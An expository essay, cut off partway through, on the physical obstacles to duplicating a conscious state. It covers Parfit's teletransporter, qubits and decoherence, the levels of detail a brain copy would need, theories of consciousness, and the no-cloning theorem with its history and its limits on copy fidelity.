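# Can a mind's physical basis be measured and recreated elsewhere? Physical obstacles to duplicating a conscious state

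## What would it take to duplicate a mind, and what might stop it?

Duplicating a conscious state means bringing about the same state of mind again by building a physical system like the one that gave rise to it. A conscious state here is what it is like for a subject at a given moment, such as seeing red while remembering a name. The usual illustration is an imaginary journey to Mars, best known from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's version, a Scanner on Earth destroys the traveller while recording the exact states of all his cells, and sends the record by radio. The message takes three minutes to reach Mars, where a Replicator builds a matching brain and body out of new matter, including the cut on the upper lip from that morning's shave.

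Parfit used the story to ask whether the person on Mars would be the traveller or merely someone exactly like him, which is a question about personal identity. An earlier question, about physics, is whether anyone could build such machines.

The story assumes that for any conscious state, there is some physical state whose existence is enough, by itself, to produce it (Knight 2025, *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*). Philosophers say that the conscious state "supervenes" on the physical state, or more plainly, that the physical state is its physical basis. People who think minds are not physical will reject this assumption. For everyone else, it is trivially true if the physical basis can be as large as the universe. It becomes interesting when the basis is small, such as a brain, because only then is there somewhere else to build a copy.

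Knight adds that many different physical states may be a basis of the same conscious state, and that anything containing a basis is also sufficient for that state. If a brain is enough, so is a brain together with a body and the Andromeda galaxy. A duplicate, then, is a second system, at another place or time, that has a physical basis of the same conscious state, even if it differs from the original in other respects. Knight also counts the person as part of the conscious state, so two people could never share one even if their experiences felt identical. The physical obstacles are the same whether or not one accepts this stricter usage.

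Halfway through Parfit's story the machine changes. A new scanner leaves the traveller alive, and he talks to his Replica on Mars over an intercom. The old machine moved him, in the sense that one traveller existed afterwards, whereas the new one copies him, so two exist. A state can also be repeated, meaning that it comes about again later, perhaps in the same system. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) imagines a climber who makes a backup before a dangerous trip and resumes life from it if the trip goes badly. Knight treats repeating as copying to a later time. The distinction between moving, copying and repeating matters because the laws of physics can permit one and forbid another. Quantum teleportation, for example, can move a quantum state to a distant place but never copy it, because the process requires a measurement that destroys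 the original.

### Quantum states, in one example

Most of the suspected obstacles come from quantum mechanics, and one small system is enough to introduce the ideas behind them. A qubit is a quantum system with two distinguishable states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. They might be the two directions of an electron's spin. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, whereas the general state of a qubit is

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1.

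This expression is the qubit's quantum state, the complete description that gives the probability of every measurement result. The numbers α and β, called amplitudes, can be negative or complex. When neither is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩.

A measurement that distinguishes 0 from 1 gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, uses an example that in this notation is √0.99 |0⟩ + √0.01 |1⟩, which gives 0 in 99 per cent of trials. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so a second measurement gives the same answer. Aaronson explains that measuring a qubit yields a single probabilistic bit of information about α and β, and the rest is permanently lost.

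A qubit in Knight's state, √0.99 |0⟩ + √0.01 |1⟩, differs physically from one drawn from a batch in which 99 per cent are in state |0⟩ and 1 per cent in state |1⟩, although both have a 99 per cent chance of giving 0 in a 0-or-1 measurement. The difference appears in a measurement that distinguishes the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, or "plus", from (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, or "minus". When the amplitudes α and β are real numbers, the probability of plus is (α + β)²/2, which is about 60 per cent for Knight's state. The batch would give plus half the time. Changing the sign in Knight's state, to √0.99 |0⟩ − √0.01 |1⟩, lowers the probability to about 40 per cent. The sign is therefore a real physical feature of the state, but the 0-or-1 measurement cannot detect it. A scanner that meets a single qubit has to choose one of these measurements and give up the other.

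Two qubits can share a joint state such as (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. If both are measured for 0 or 1, the results always agree, with 00 and 11 equally likely. If each qubit had its own state, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ for one and c|0⟩ + d|1⟩ for the other, the joint state would contain |01⟩ with amplitude ad and |10⟩ with amplitude bc. Both amplitudes would have to be zero, but that would also remove either |00⟩ or |11⟩. No pair of separate states can therefore describe the two qubits, which is what it means for them to be entangled. Each qubit still has a reduced state, which gives the odds of every result obtainable from that qubit alone. Here those odds are 50-50 for any measurement. Entanglement can persist over any distance, but it cannot be used to send messages. Aaronson stresses that nothing one experimenter does to the first qubit changes the odds of any result another can get from the second.

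Measuring devices are physical systems too. Knight follows a device as it interacts with the lopsided qubit, and the outcome is a joint state in which "device reads 0" goes with |0⟩ and "device reads 1" goes with |1⟩. In other words, the device and the qubit become entangled. (Physicists disagree about what happens next. On some interpretations one of the two terms disappears, while on the many-worlds interpretation both remain, each with its own observer. Either way, an observer finds one result.)

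A stray air molecule can do the same thing without an observer. If it bounces off differently depending on whether the qubit is 0 or 1, the two become entangled, and the chance of getting plus moves towards 50 per cent, from 60 for the state with the plus sign and from 40 for the state with the minus sign. Once the molecule's two possible paths are fully distinguishable, no measurement on the qubit alone can recover the sign. This loss of usable quantum behaviour through entanglement with the surroundings is called decoherence, and it happens quickly in warm, crowded places. It does not change the 99-to-1 odds of finding 0 or 1. This is why the everyday world contains robust records, which are physical facts, such as which neurons connect to which, that can be read without significantly disturbing them.

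### The suspected obstacles

Knight's 2025 paper argues from special relativity that nobody can copy or repeat a person's conscious state. If that is right, something physical must stand in the way, and Knight offers a list of candidates. Perhaps no one can measure the physical basis well enough, or perhaps no one can recreate it elsewhere, for one or more of these reasons:

- Some of the information that specifies the state is in distant particles that no one can reach.
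- Measuring the information destroys it, much as measuring the qubit destroys α and β.
- Quantum uncertainty, which limits how precisely one can know a particle's position and momentum together, keeps the measurement too coarse.
- The state includes entanglement with distant particles, which no one can measure or recreate.
- The state is simply too large to measure or to build again.

These are conjectures, and Knight does not argue for any one of them in particular. Two of them are easy to confuse. Information in a distant particle is like a page of a book kept in another building, and fetching it would complete the book. Entanglement with a distant particle is stranger because the missing part is the joint state, which neither particle's reduced state contains.

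Sheer size is not a specifically quantum obstacle to copying a mind, but measurement, uncertainty and entanglement are. The no-cloning theorem underlies these quantum obstacles. It rules out any process that turns one system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state into two systems in that state. Knight calls no-cloning the only known physical mechanism that prevents multiple copies of the same thing. Aaronson reaches much the same view after considering classical alternatives, such as the difficulty of isolating a system perfectly from its environment or of measuring a position to infinite precision. Either of those would need a substantial further argument to count as a fundamental bar to copying.

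### Eddington, Bohr and Turing

The idea that quantum physics might prevent us from examining a living brain is almost as old as quantum mechanics. Aaronson traces it to the popular books of the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington, which Alan Turing, later a founder of computer science, read avidly as a teenager. In 1932 the 19-year-old Turing wrote to the mother of his dead friend Christopher Morcom that we cannot know the exact state of atoms and electrons, since our instruments are made of them too. He also suggested that the will determines how atoms act in some part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect.

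In August of the same year, the physicist Niels Bohr made a similar argument about animals when he opened a congress on light therapy in Copenhagen. He argued that studying an animal's organs closely enough to say what each atom contributed would kill it. He concluded that some uncertainty about the physical condition of a living thing must remain, perhaps just enough to let it "hide its ultimate secrets from us". Bohr was not claiming that life or mind is a quantum phenomenon. The printed lecture, *Light and Life* (Bohr, 1933), denies that atomic phenomena resemble living organisms any more closely than ordinary physical effects do. A 1938 lecture, reprinted in Bohr's *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, compares observing an atom with observing one's own thoughts, but adds that the comparison implies no closer relation between atomic physics and psychology.

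Bohr's point is a limited argument against duplication. A fatal examination would prevent copying, since the original would not survive, but it would not by itself prevent moving a mind elsewhere. Parfit's first scanner also kills the traveller, and the journey still succeeds if the record is complete.

Turing returned to Eddington in a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which argued that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Turing conceded that the argument involved assumptions a critic could reasonably challenge. One was that calculation could in principle predict a brain's behaviour, which Eddington had denied because of the indeterminacy principle. Another was that the computer had enough storage, which Turing guessed would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day.

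Eddington's objection was about prediction, and it does not rule out duplication. Two qubits in the same state can give different results when measured, so chance in what a brain does next does not prevent a second brain from sharing its present state. The obstacle would be not knowing that present state, which is where Aaronson places the relevant limit. Someone who knows a quantum state can calculate the odds of any later result, but measurement alone cannot reveal an unknown state. Aaronson considers it an unsolved scientific question whether such limits protect human brains from scanning and copying, because either answer is consistent with all known physics and biology.

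### In principle or in practice, exact or adequate

Turing's two assumptions fail in different ways. If Eddington was right, no machine of any size would help, whereas a shortage of storage would require only a bigger machine. Parfit calls a case "deeply impossible" if it contravenes the laws of nature and "technically impossible" if it is merely beyond our technology. Aaronson makes the same distinction. When physicists ask whether information "can" get from one point to another, they do not care whether a telephone line connects the two. Whether anyone "can" scan a brain should likewise depend only on what the laws of physics allow to arbitrarily advanced technology. Merely practical difficulties carry little weight in this debate, because the other side can always imagine a future full of brain-scanning nanorobots.

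Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, thought that making an exact copy of a brain would obviously remain impossible, but that it seemed "merely technically impossible". Knight replies, in effect, that philosophers who speak of an "exact physical copy" do not know what they mean. A classical copy would need infinite precision, which does not exist in the physical world, and the no-cloning theorem rules out a quantum one.

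Much of this disagreement is about whether a copy must be exact. An exact copy shares the original's full quantum state, while an adequate copy shares only what the conscious state depends on, which may be far less. Parfit's Scanner, for example, records the states of cells but not of every electron. According to Knight, if the physical basis of a conscious state depends only on how certain cells act as switches, one could specify it completely and rebuild it, even as a digital computer. If it depends on quantum effects, the no-cloning theorem may prevent anyone from specifying it at all.

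For each suspected obstacle, we therefore need to ask whether it comes from physical law or only from limits of cost, tools and skill, and whether it prevents an adequate copy or only an exact one. A physical law can prevent an exact copy without preventing an adequate one. For example, physical law prevents anyone from reading both amplitudes of a single unknown qubit, so it can't be copied exactly. But if all that matters is whether the qubit is 0 or 1, and decoherence has already made that a robust record, the law doesn't prevent an adequate copy. An obstacle like this would block the duplication of a mind only if conscious states depended on the fine quantum detail that a scan must lose.

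## How exact would a duplicate have to be?

Each obstacle on Knight's list matters only above some degree of precision. The no-cloning theorem and the uncertainty principle are obstacles only if the duplicate must match fine quantum detail. Size is also less of a problem for a coarse copy, because a list of neurons is far shorter than a list of atoms. So before we can say that physics rules out a duplicate, we need some idea of how much of the original it must match.

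### Levels of detail

| Level | What a copy keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The state of each part, and how it depends on the other parts and on inputs | The material, and whatever goes on inside each part |
| Wiring and synapse strengths | Which neurons connect to which, and how strongly | The firing under way, and the chemistry in and around the cells |
| Molecular states | The kinds, amounts, places and shapes of proteins, signalling chemicals and ions | The exact place and motion of each atom |
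| Atomic positions | Where each atom sits | The atoms' motions and the quantum relations between them |
| Full quantum state | Everything physical about the brain taken by itself | Only its entanglement with the rest of the world |

The top row describes a computation, a pattern of dependence that silicon chips might have just as cells do, while the lower rows describe a particular piece of tissue in increasing detail. So people who disagree about what a copy needs may be disagreeing about how detailed the match must be or about what the copy must be made of.

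Copying behaviour alone does not meet the standard in any row of the table. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. The report defines an emulation as something that reproduces the internal causes of the behaviour at some chosen level of biological detail.

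Errors matter within a level too. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that reconstructions of a fruit fly larva's brain probably miss some synapses. If synapses hold memories, missing synapses in a copy of a human brain could erase or distort some of those memories.

If a brain is enough for a conscious state, then so is its full quantum state, the bottom level of the table. The dispute is over how much less detail would do. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for modelling brains in software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) thought that a one-to-one material copy would reproduce a mind but was probably far more detailed than necessary. They based this on an assumption they called scale separation, that large-scale events can be insensitive to the details of events on a much smaller scale. For example, a physicist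 can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following each atom. Fluid turbulence has no such separation, so predicting it means simulating the small scale as well.

No one yet knows whether brains resemble lasers or turbulence in this respect. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that stimulating a single neuron can sway a sensory decision, so small disturbances sometimes grow. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that engineers build the separation into computers on purpose, while evolution had no reason to build it into brains, where it may be partly or wholly missing. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that software emulation would be infeasible without it. A material duplicate like the one in Parfit's story would still be possible, but its builders would have to copy the brain in finer detail.

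### What theories of consciousness require of a copy

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together, whatever those parts are made of. Chalmers (1995) defends a precise version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Specifying a system's functional organization means listing its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. Chalmers claims that two systems with the same organization, in corresponding states, have exactly the same kind of experience, provided the description is fine enough to determine how they would behave. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough.

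Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If the all-chip system at the end had no experience, then experience either vanished at a single replacement, a jump unlike anything in the known fundamental laws, or faded along the way. A person halfway through the fade would praise the bright red uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing a tepid pink. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experienced. Chalmers finds that very hard to believe and concludes that experience stays the same throughout, though he offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

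Seth relays the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If the material matters, experience would change as the chips went in, and the person might not notice. Seth also doubts that such chips could exist. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, passes through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, which ties their signals to their chemistry. Mogensen adds in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only neurons and their supporting cells could have the required organization. These objections apply much more to a silicon copy than to a duplicate grown or assembled from ordinary cells.

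Integrated information theory sets a different requirement, that the duplicate's hardware have the right causal structure. The theory holds that consciousness is a physical system's power to affect itself as a single whole, which supporters measure as integrated information. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, consider a computer that simulates the biophysics of every relevant neuron and synapse in a human brain. They argue that the simulation would not be conscious, just as a simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states explicitly that a silicon brain would meet the requirement if its physical causal structure closely resembled ours. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that silent neurons also count under the theory, so reproducing only the firing cells would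 not be enough.

The theory does not fix the level of detail in advance. Albantakis and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, allow the relevant units to be anything from brain regions to atoms or smaller, and the right ones are those that give the system the most integrated information. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, give an example with four on-off units, A, B, C and D, that influence one another with some randomness. When the units are treated separately, no combination of them scores above 0.044 for integrated information. Grouping A with B and C with D into two larger units, each on only when both its members are on, raises the score to 1.004.

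If those two larger units are the right ones, which would take further checking to establish, a larger unit is off whenever at least one of its members is off. That means 9 of the 16 possible arrangements of A, B, C and D count as the same state, with both larger units off. A duplicate could have A on where the original had it off without any difference in experience. Marshall and colleagues similarly conclude that a change in the timing or rate of a neuron's firing can affect the rest of the brain without changing experience. They mention minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons, as possible units, with a state lasting about 30 milliseconds, but only as an example. If they are right, a duplicate could differ from the original in a great deal of microscopic detail, though its units would still have to influence one another with the same probabilities as the original's.

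Seth's own view, biological naturalism, is that only living things are conscious. He starts from the fact that every cell, including neurons, constantly rebuilds itself and maintains its boundary, so what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is. A computer simulation of rain makes nothing wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything either. However, implementing the brain's mechanisms at the right level of detail would by definition produce consciousness, and the limiting case is a physically identical replica. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Either way, biological naturalism rules out a software duplicate but not a living replica.

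Only quantum theories of mind require a duplicate to match the original down to the level in the table's last row. In the best-known one, the mathematician Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff place consciousness in quantum processes inside microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen cells. Sandberg and Bostrom, who saw no evidence for such processes, estimated that the brain's neurons contain about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each held one qubit, an ordinary computer could not track their joint state, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought a suitable quantum computer might. Even on this theory, a duplicate would not obviously need the quantum state of every water molecule in the head, but it would need the quantum states that matter for experience. The no-cloning theorem would be an obstacle for anyone who tried to copy those states without already knowing them.

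### What a brain can survive

People persist even though their brains change constantly, which gives some evidence about what a copy could leave out. If a physical detail changes drastically while some feature of the person stays the same, that feature cannot depend on the detail's exact value.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a copy can ignore energy differences smaller than the energy of random molecular motion, about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule at body temperature, unless they occur in well-isolated parts or in processes too fast for heat to affect. They also compare electrical signals in brain tissue, which fluctuate by millivolts, with background noise of tens of microvolts. The signal is roughly a hundred times the noise, so about seven binary digits are enough to record it. Knight is right that a perfect classical copy would need infinite precision, but the brain itself does not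 hold its voltages steady to more than a few digits. The exception for isolated parts matters because quantum theories of mind need that kind of protection from heat.

Larger structures change too. Most of the connections that excite a neuron end on tiny knobs called dendritic spines, and Sandberg and Bostrom report that these can change within hours or days, although most last for months. Medical scanning alters the brain at the other end of the scale. A magnetic resonance scanner uses radio pulses to tip the nuclear spins of hydrogen atoms throughout the head, which changes the brain's quantum state on a huge scale, and patients go on thinking and talking inside it. Their memories and experiences evidently do not depend on the exact directions of those spins. (The pulses are tuned to hydrogen and hardly affect other nuclei, so the lesson does not extend to every spin in the brain.)

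General anaesthesia suspends consciousness for hours, and patients wake with their memories and personalities. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops and then halt the circulation. Patients can still recall long-term memories afterwards, which Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, take as a sign that such memories do not need continuous activity. They also cite a finding that drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory when given around the time of learning, but not six or more days later. Together with recoveries from coma and from near-drowning in cold water, this evidence makes a good case that memory and character rest on durable structure.

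It is unclear which structures in the brain store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe an experiment in which the dendritic spines on mature neurons disappeared in the cold and came back in the same places on warming. Memories can apparently survive the temporary loss of spines, so spines may not be their only store. But something must have kept the information about where the spines belonged, and a scanner that recorded only the visible shape of the cold tissue might have missed it.

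The argument is much weaker for a conscious state at a particular moment. Whatever a person was experiencing ends when the brain goes electrically silent, and the structure that survives makes later states possible. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that a scan of structure alone may lose the current pattern of firing, calcium levels, the supply of transmitter at each synapse and diffusing signal chemicals, and they expect the result to be amnesia for the period just before the scan. This is a small loss if the goal is to preserve the person, but it may defeat the goal of duplicating what the person was experiencing. Chalmers makes the related point that a sleeping twin with wiring identical to his own does not share his experiences.

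Heat and magnetic resonance are better evidence because they act on people who are awake. But they show only that people notice nothing, and Seth points out, in discussing neural replacement, that a person's experience can change without their noticing. Even if random molecular motion makes no difference, a change in the averages still might. Signalling chemicals such as dopamine affect mood and perception, so a copy could place individual molecules differently but would probably still need the right amounts in the right places. From this evidence, I think a duplicate of a momentary state needs the wiring, the activity under way and much of the chemistry, and that nothing about the mind's ordinary robustness suggests it needs the exact quantum state.

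### What neuroscientists think a copy needs

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists how much detail would be needed, though only for long-term memory. They surveyed 312 people between August and October 2024, of whom 33 were experts on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 12.1 per cent of the invited experts and 7.3 per cent of the invited conference presenters responded, and 230 people finished the questionnaire, so the sample may not represent the field.

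Most respondents (70.5 per cent) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Fewer, 45.6 per cent, thought that someone could in principle recover at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. When asked what else someone might need to recover a memory, 46.5 per cent chose recordings of changing neural activity, and only 5.2 per cent chose quantum-level properties.

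The researchers also asked how detailed the snapshot would have to be. Most respondents thought that it would need to include the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, and most thought that atomic-level features were unnecessary. This seems at odds with the 70.5 per cent who had said that memory is stored mainly in the wiring, but the answers are compatible if molecules are needed to show how strong a synapse is. Respondents also estimated the chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions, with chemical fixatives and deep cold, would retain some decodable long-term memories. The median was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent.

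The survey records opinions, which are not evidence about how memory works, and the available evidence is incomplete. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found substantial support for the idea that synapses store memories, but no conclusive proof. The survey is also of little use for understanding consciousness, because a conscious state, unlike a memory, cannot sit unused for years.

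Researchers who want to emulate whole brains have been unsure for nearly two decades how much detail a copy would need. "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) set out eleven levels of detail, from abstract computational modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the paper, the consensus was levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need to include the states or distribution of protein complexes.

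Zanichelli and colleagues call the necessary level of detail "a central, unresolved question". They ask whether an emulation must reproduce each neuron or go down to individual molecules and their shapes. They also list gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), glial cells and neuromodulators among the features whose importance is poorly understood. Their definition of a "minimal brain emulation" only separates emulations from looser simulations, and a model that meets it may still be inaccurate.

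To remedy this, they propose collecting every kind of data from the same small animals, such as worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, and finding out which details a model needs to predict the animal's neural activity and behaviour. That could settle how much detail brain function requires. They leave consciousness aside, and the method alone could not settle what it requires. Chalmers would expect a sufficiently fine-grained emulation that passed every test to have the original's experiences, while Tononi and Koch would say that an ordinary computer running the same emulation had none.

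## What does quantum physics forbid when a state is copied?

The no-cloning theorem matters only if a duplicate must match the original in fine quantum detail. The theorem is simple to prove, but it is often easy to overstate because it permits several kinds of copying and allows a state to move from one place to another.

### Two short proofs

Imagine a copier that takes an original qubit and a blank qubit in state |0⟩. It must at least handle the two simplest originals:

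|0⟩|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

The first symbol in each pair is the original, and the second is the blank, which becomes the copy. Physicists can build a device that does this. But quantum evolution is linear, which means that a superposition turns into the same superposition of whatever its parts would have turned into. Given the original α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the device therefore produces

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩,

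whereas two genuine copies would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

The two results differ unless α or β is zero, which completes the proof. Ortigoso (2017) gives it in two lines in *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*.

Two true copies of Knight's lopsided qubit, √0.99 |0⟩ + √0.01 |1⟩, would give different readings in about 2 per cent of trials, but the device's two qubits always agree. Neither qubit alone retains the sign between the amplitudes, which is also lost when a stray air molecule becomes entangled with the qubit. A different device could copy the plus and minus states correctly, but it would fail on 0 and 1.

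The other proof uses the overlap between two states, a measure of how alike they are. For qubits with real amplitudes, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and c|0⟩ + d|1⟩, the overlap is s = ac + bd. It is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if some measurement can tell them apart every time, as with |0⟩ and |1⟩. Knight's state and the version with a minus sign have an overlap of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

When an isolated system evolves, the overlap between any two of its possible starting states never changes. The overlap between two pairs of systems is the product of the separate overlaps. Before copying, the blank is the same whichever original goes in, so the overlap is s × 1 = s. After copying it would be s × s. A copier that handles both originals therefore requires

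s = s²,

and only 0 and 1 satisfy that equation. Knight's two states would have to go from 0.98 to 0.9604. Adding machinery does not help, because any trace that the original leaves in the machinery can only push the final overlap lower still.

Barnum, Caves and colleagues explain in *Noncommuting mixed states cannot be broadcast* that a copier would make overlapping states easier to tell apart than quantum physics allows. No measurement on a single specimen can reliably distinguish two such states. But someone with a copier could make a thousand copies of the specimen, which would reduce an overlap of 0.98 to about two in a billion, and then tell the states apart almost every time.

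### A theorem found twice, and nearly a third time

The theorem became famous because of a proposal for signalling faster than light. In 1982 the physicist Nick Herbert suggested that two people, Alice and Bob, could share entangled qubits and communicate by choosing what to measure. Scarani, Iblisdir and colleagues reconstruct the scheme in *Quantum cloning*. Alice measures either whether her qubit is 0 or 1, or whether it is plus or minus. Bob then makes two perfect copies of his qubit and measures whether each is 0 or 1. His two results always agree if Alice measured for 0 or 1, but disagree half the time if she measured for plus or minus. With enough entangled pairs, Bob would learn Alice's choice at once, however far away she was.

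According to Ortigoso, the physicist Asher Peres, a referee of Herbert's paper, knew it had to be wrong but recommended publication because he expected the search for the error to be worthwhile. In August of that year, William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek sent a refutation to *Nature*, and Dennis Dieks sent another to *Physics Letters*. Both showed that linearity makes Bob's copier impossible.

Ortigoso points out that James Park had already published an explicit proof of the no-cloning theorem in 1970. Park assumed that a single copier works on |0⟩, on |1⟩ and on their equal superposition, and derived the contradiction 1/√2 = 1/2. He was studying whether a measurement could leave its object undisturbed, and his abstract and conclusions don't mention copying. When Ortigoso wrote, Park's paper had 11 citations and Wootters and Zurek's had more than 2,000.

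The physicist Eugene Wigner also came close to the no-cloning theorem in 1961, when he tentatively treated an organism's "living state" as a quantum state and asked which physical processes could turn one such state into two. He found that almost none could, and concluded that biological reproduction looked like a miracle to a physicist. Scarani and colleagues explain his mistake. DNA stores information in which molecule sits at each place, and no molecule is in a superposition of adenine and thymine, so the theorem does not apply when cells copy DNA.

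Wigner calculated what would follow if life depended on an exact quantum state, and ordinary reproduction shows that it does not. There is no comparable test of whether a mind depends on one, because nobody has ever duplicated a mind.

### What the theorem allows

The no-cloning theorem applies to arbitrary unknown states. Aaronson notes that anyone who knows how to prepare a state can run the procedure again. Copying an unknown state is roughly equivalent to learning what it is. Someone with a perfect copier could make thousands of copies, measure them in different ways and work out the amplitudes, and someone who knew the amplitudes could make the copies. The theorem applies to a brain's quantum state because the brain grew without any recipe for that state.

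States with zero overlap can also be copied when nobody knows in advance which one is present, because a machine can read the state without disturbing it and write it again. Ordinary copying is possible in a quantum world because different pieces of classical information, such as the letters on a page, correspond to states that do not overlap, according to a standard textbook by Nielsen and Chuang that Ortigoso quotes. A robust record in the brain, such as whether two neurons connect, can be copied for the same reason.

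The theorem also allows two systems to be in the same state. Scarani and colleagues estimate that a pulse in a telecom fibre still has about 100 photons when it reaches an amplifier. These photons are all in the same quantum state, which is why the amplifier can add more with very little error. Two brains could be in the same quantum state without breaking any physical law, even by coincidence. The theorem rules out a procedure that takes a brain in an unknown state and reliably puts a second brain into that state while leaving the first one in it. Knight's claim that no-cloning is the only known mechanism that prevents multiple copies is true in this sense.

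The parts of real brain tissue are entangled with their surroundings, so each part has only a reduced state, which behaves like a batch of qubits in different states. Physicists call such states mixed. Copying a mixed state can be held to a looser standard called broadcasting, in which each of two systems must have the right reduced state but the two may be correlated with each other. Barnum and colleagues proved that a machine can meet even this standard only if the possible states commute.

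For qubits, states commute when they are mixtures of the same two distinguishable states. One batch might be 99 per cent |0⟩ and 1 per cent |1⟩, and another 60 per cent |0⟩ and 40 per cent |1⟩. The simple 0-or-1 copier from the first proof can broadcast these, since each output has the right odds even though the two outputs always agree. But no machine can broadcast a pair of states if one is an unequal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩ and the other is an unequal mixture of plus and minus. Noise alone therefore does not get around the theorem, though decoherence often does, because it tends to turn a system's state into a mixture of one fixed set of alternatives.

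A recently discovered way of making encrypted copies of a qubit is consistent with the no-cloning theorem. *Encrypted Qubits can be Cloned* (2025) describes how a qubit can interact with any number of others, each already entangled with a partner, to produce that many scrambled copies. A person with the key can restore any one copy perfectly, but doing so uses up the key, so the others can never be read. *Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will* (2026) reports that the method works on IBM quantum processors with up to 154 qubits.

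These copies would protect a stored state against loss, but they would not help Aaronson's climber, who makes a backup before climbing a mountain. Restoring the backup while the climber's own quantum state was still intact would produce two readable copies, which the theorem forbids.

### How good can an imperfect copy be?

The theorem rules out perfect copies of unknown states but allows imperfect ones. The usual measure of how close a copy is to the original is fidelity, the probability that the copy passes a test that the original state would always pass. A perfect copy has a fidelity of 1, and a qubit in a randomly chosen state has an average fidelity of 1/2.

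In 1996 Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery designed a machine that turns one unknown qubit into two copies, each with a fidelity of 5/6, whatever the original state. *Optimal Universal and State-Dependent Quantum Cloning* proves that no machine that works equally well on all states can do better. Each copy is in effect two-thirds original and one-third random noise. Its fidelity is higher than two-thirds because the noise passes a test for the original state half the time.

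Measuring the qubit and building a new one from the result does worse. Suppose the machine measures for 0 or 1 and prepares whatever it finds. It is always right if the original was |0⟩ or |1⟩ and right half the time if the original was plus or minus. Averaged over all possible states, the fidelity is 2/3. No cleverer measurement beats this on a single specimen. With M specimens in the same state, *Optimal universal quantum cloning and state estimation* gives the best possible fidelity as

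(M + 1)/(M + 2),

which is 2/3 for one specimen and about 0.99 for a hundred. Measuring many specimens is how physicists identify unknown states in the laboratory, but a person has only one brain.

Parfit's Scanner falls under the lower limit because it converts the traveller into a radio message, which is ordinary information that anyone can store and reuse. *Optical Quantum Cloning* explains that as the number of copies grows without limit, the best possible cloning becomes no better than measuring the state and rebuilding it. A scan that could produce any number of replicas can therefore reach a fidelity of at most 2/3 on each wholly unknown qubit. The higher limit of 5/6 applies only to a machine that makes two copies directly, without reducing the state to data.

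These fidelities multiply when many qubits are copied, so the chance that every copy passes the test falls quickly. Suppose a mind depended on 100 qubits, each in an independent and completely unknown state. If the best cloning machine copied them one at a time, the chance that all 100 copies would pass is (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about one in a hundred million. If the qubits were measured and rebuilt instead, the chance is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or roughly two in a billion billion.

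Yet about 83 of the 100 cloned qubits would pass on average. The copy would almost certainly fail if the mind depends on the exact joint state, but it might be adequate if the mind can tolerate errors in about one qubit in six.

### Moving a state without copying it

In 1993 Charles Bennett and colleagues discovered quantum teleportation, a way to transfer an unknown quantum state perfectly to a distant system. It moves the state but not the matter, so the receiver must already have a suitable particle. The protocol for a single qubit α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ goes as follows.

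1. The sender and receiver share an entangled pair, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and each keeps one qubit of it. They can do this long before there is anything to send.
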